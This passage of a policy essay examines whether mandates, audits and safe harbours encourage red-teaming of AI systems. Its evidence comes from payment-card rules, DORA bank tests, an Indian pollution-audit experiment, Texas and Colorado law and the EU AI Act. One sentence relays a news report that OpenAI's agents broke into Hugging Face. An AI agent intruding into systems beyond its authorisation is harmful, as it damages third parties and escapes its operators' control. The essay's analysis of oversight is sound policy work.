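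The net effect therefore depends on whom the law covers. Suppose 30 of 100 companies test carefully and catch 80% of their serious faults, while the other 70 catch none. A law raises the rate at those 70 companies to 40%, but its paperwork distracts the 30 careful companies, whose rate drops to 70%. The average company now catches 49% of its faults instead of 24%. But if the 30 careful companies build the systems that could do 90% of the damage, the share of faults caught, weighted by damage, falls from 72% to 67%.

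These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law aimed only at frontier developers needs more care than one aimed at everyone. Some frontier developers already do a lot of testing that a bad rule could displace. Others publish no evidence of testing, judging by the Future of Life Institute's grades.

Audit costs also weigh more heavily on small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $300,000 audit would take 15% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $2 million, but 0.0015% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion. Another commenter replied that audits cost little compared with developing an AI system, which is true of frontier models but not of a small firm's chatbot. Lighter requirements for lower-risk systems would help, as would government support with compliance.

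A duty to report findings could also lead companies to write fewer of them down, for the same reasons that red-team reports already worry lawyers. No one seems to have measured this effect for AI. A law can reduce the risk by letting companies report findings to a regulator confidentially, though the public then learns less.

### Required tests under the payment-card standard

Since 2004 the big card companies have required businesses that handle card details to follow a common security standard. It is mostly a private rule, enforced through the banks that process a shop's payments. A bank can pass on fines or refuse to handle the shop's cards. The standard requires many of these businesses to have a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems. The testers may be employees, but they must be independent of the people who run those systems. The business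 must fix any exploitable weaknesses and then test again. Many small shops that leave payments to a specialist only fill in a questionnaire.

On paper this is a good rule, because it sets a minimum, has a penalty and requires repairs, but many companies don't fully comply between their formal yearly reviews. Verizon, which sells assessments under the standard, found that only 20% of its customers met every requirement at an interim check in 2014. The share rose to 55% in 2016 and fell to 28% in 2019. Between 2013 and 2014 compliance improved on 11 of the standard's 12 main requirements, but on the other, security testing, it fell from 40% to 33%.

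Testing can therefore decline under a mandate too, at least when enforcers check once a year. That requirement covers several kinds of test, so a company that failed it may still have commissioned its yearly penetration test. The figures also come from Verizon's own customers, who are not a random sample.

It is harder to show whether compliance prevents break-ins. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant at the time. That doesn't show the standard works, because if four in five companies would fail an unexpected check, most breached companies would be non-compliant even if the standard were useless. Investigators also look much harder after a breach, so they are more likely to find failures. In a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, 64% of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in the previous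 two years, against 38% of the others. But a security company paid for the survey, and well-run organisations may be both more compliant and harder to breach.

A certified company can still be breached. Target's chief executive said an assessor had certified the company under the standard in September 2013, about two months before its breach began.

A 2014 study of American healthcare organisations by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson gives some support to worries about box-ticking. They found that security spending ahead of a breach reduced later failures, but did less good when organisations spent under external pressure. The pressure may still have helped, because some of those organisations might have spent nothing without it, and weaker protection is better than none.

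The standard also shows that private rules become outdated. Its council published version 4.0 in March 2022, and the last of the new requirements became compulsory three years later. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A rule that requires a company to test "after any significant change" stays useful much longer than one that lists particular attacks, because it also covers new attacks.

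### Bank tests under DORA

The EU's law on bank security, DORA, sets more detailed rules for the quality of tests than Article 55 does for AI. Its technical rules require at least 12 weeks of active testing on the bank's live systems. The largest banks must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff with permission, but they must use external testers for every third test. Afterwards the firm sends the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs.

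This shows that a law can protect something as practical as testing time. But a fixed 12 weeks would suit AI badly, because a new model might come out before testers had finished with the old one. An AI rule might instead require a long test for a major new model and shorter ones for updates.

There is little public evidence yet about what DORA has changed. The first three-year cycle of tests runs until January 2028, and supervisors keep individual results confidential. The Bank of England publishes summaries of findings from its older CBEST tests, and the same basic weaknesses recur, such as poor passwords and out-of-date software. This could mean that banks neglect what testers tell them, or equally that good attackers always find the weakest point and large banks have many old systems. The summaries do show that tests under a watchful supervisor keep producing unwelcome findings, which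 a yearly exercise for show would not.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord doesn't specify what qualifications external auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might assess controls it had helped design, or accept a scope that left out the largest risks and then issue a favourable report.

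Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from accreditation rules that shut out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by another auditor, is open about that interest and argues that a credible market would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. NTIA warned that strict credentials could leave too few people to do the work. Desai's criticism can still be right, and people with less financial interest have made a similar one.

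In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, though also some people who run evaluation companies. The letter followed calls from several AI companies' leaders to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. It asks for evaluators who:

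- have no other significant business with the developer and no pay that depends on their findings
- get the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff
- can speak directly to the board and publish their conclusions, after limited redactions
- have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that survives a critical report

The letter doesn't forbid a developer from paying its evaluators. An experiment in India suggests how much that could matter.

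Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year. Auditors needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. Critics of the Accord want much the same safeguards. Yet plant operators, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the Gujarat reports were unreliable.

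For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
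| Checks on the auditor | None | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the old system can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants over the limit for fine particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result.

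The plants also polluted 28% less under the new system, and most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of almost one plant in ten. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. A simple calculation suggests why they work together. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the firm an expected $300,000 a year. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always detects a false report, the penalty for lying must exceed $1.5 million to deter it. If someone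 other than the developer assigns the auditor and sets the fee, the firm no longer faces that loss, and a small penalty is enough.

Assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic suggests, would copy part of the Gujarat system, but the Accord copies none of it. Even truthful audits might change less under the Accord than they did in Gujarat, because no regulator is ready to act on the reports. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring dust. A second team can repeat a dust reading within a few weeks and compare the two numbers, while two good red teams may find different faults in the same model. The second team could repeat the first team's attacks to check the reported success rates, but that wouldn't reveal faults that both teams had missed.

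Government testers avoid the problem of payment but face other pressures. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The report does not show that anyone changed a test result, but a White House that has praised the companies' self-policing might not welcome a damning result.

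### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A legislature can also encourage testing without requiring it by offering a safe harbour, which is a legal defence or a lighter penalty. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars courts from holding a company liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

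The defence looks generous, since that clause doesn't expressly require the company to repair what it found. In practice it gives companies little reason to pay for a red team:

- The law mostly forbids deliberate acts, such as building a system intended to encourage suicide or to discriminate illegally. Red teams mainly find faults that nobody intended.
- The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time. A company that never tested can escape that way too.
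- The defence covers the attorney general's lawsuits under this law. It gives no protection from a bereaved family that sues for negligence.
- The largest penalty for a single violation that can't be fixed is $200,000. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day, and would have to run for about two months to match the $2.5 million annual cost of the red team in the earlier example.

Colorado's safe harbour required more. Before the state's 2024 AI Act was due to take effect, IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, explained that it offered a defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of adversarial testing or red-teaming. The company also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Testing could have found real violations, because the act imposed broad duties to prevent AI discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, and such discrimination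 can be accidental.

Nobody ever used the defence, because Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it drops the duties to manage risk and assess impacts. Companies must instead tell people when software helps to make an important decision about them, and explain decisions that go against them. The law firm's account of enforcement includes a 60-day chance to fix violations but mentions no defence for testing. Such a defence would be worth much less anyway, because without the broad duties companies have less liability to be protected from.

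The Gordon–Loeb model shows another difficulty, which is that a safe harbour with a low bar can reduce testing. In the earlier example, a company facing a $10 million loss did best to spend about $610,000 on testing and repairs. If a safe harbour halves the loss to $5 million for a company that has done any testing, the company has less to lose and its best spending falls to $400,000. A higher bar can increase testing. If the safe harbour applies only to companies that spend at least $1 million, the company spends that much, because qualifying lowers its total expected cost from about $1.31 million to $1.23 million. A law would have to set the bar by the quality of the work, however, since a company could spend $1 million on poor testing.

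Older safe harbours offer only indirect evidence. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. Several other states have passed similar laws. There seems to be no study of whether businesses in those states improved their security more than businesses elsewhere.

The Environmental Protection Agency has a longer record of reducing penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Self-selection is a problem here too, because companies chose whether to report. But the policy at least resembles Colorado's lost defence in that it rewards companies for fixing problems as well as finding them.

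Rewarding a precaution by itself is riskier. Many American states excuse companies from telling customers about stolen data if the data was encrypted. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied hospitals in 2011 and found that publicised data losses did not fall where hospitals used encryption. Losses through missing equipment and dishonest staff rose. Hospitals may have relaxed other precautions, and a company that treats a red-team certificate as proof of safety could do the same.

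### The first sixteen months of the European duty

The first year of the EU's duty to test was a weak trial of a mandate, because the AI Office could not yet impose fines. The Commission had also promised to treat companies that signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out all of it immediately. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

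Companies' conduct during that year shows little sign of a sudden improvement. The Future of Life Institute's summer index still listed no human uplift trials, although the duty applied to several of the developers it covered. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The duty was probably already in force. OpenAI's outside testers may have had more time with GPT-5.5 than with its early 2025 models, but European law was only one of several pressures on the company by then.

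The most useful evidence is not public. Companies that signed the Code send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, but outsiders may see only a summary. The AI Office's requests for information give developers a new reason to record what they tested and for how long. If the AI Office publishes aggregate figures from those records, outsiders could see whether testing time has grown.

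Mistral, the French developer, came last in the index, but this is a weak argument against the European approach. Its low grade reflects a lack of public evidence, and it may have sent the AI Office much more than it published. One company's grade is also not enough to judge how the law affected other companies, or what Mistral would have done without it. The index's evidence also dates from before the AI Office could fine anyone.
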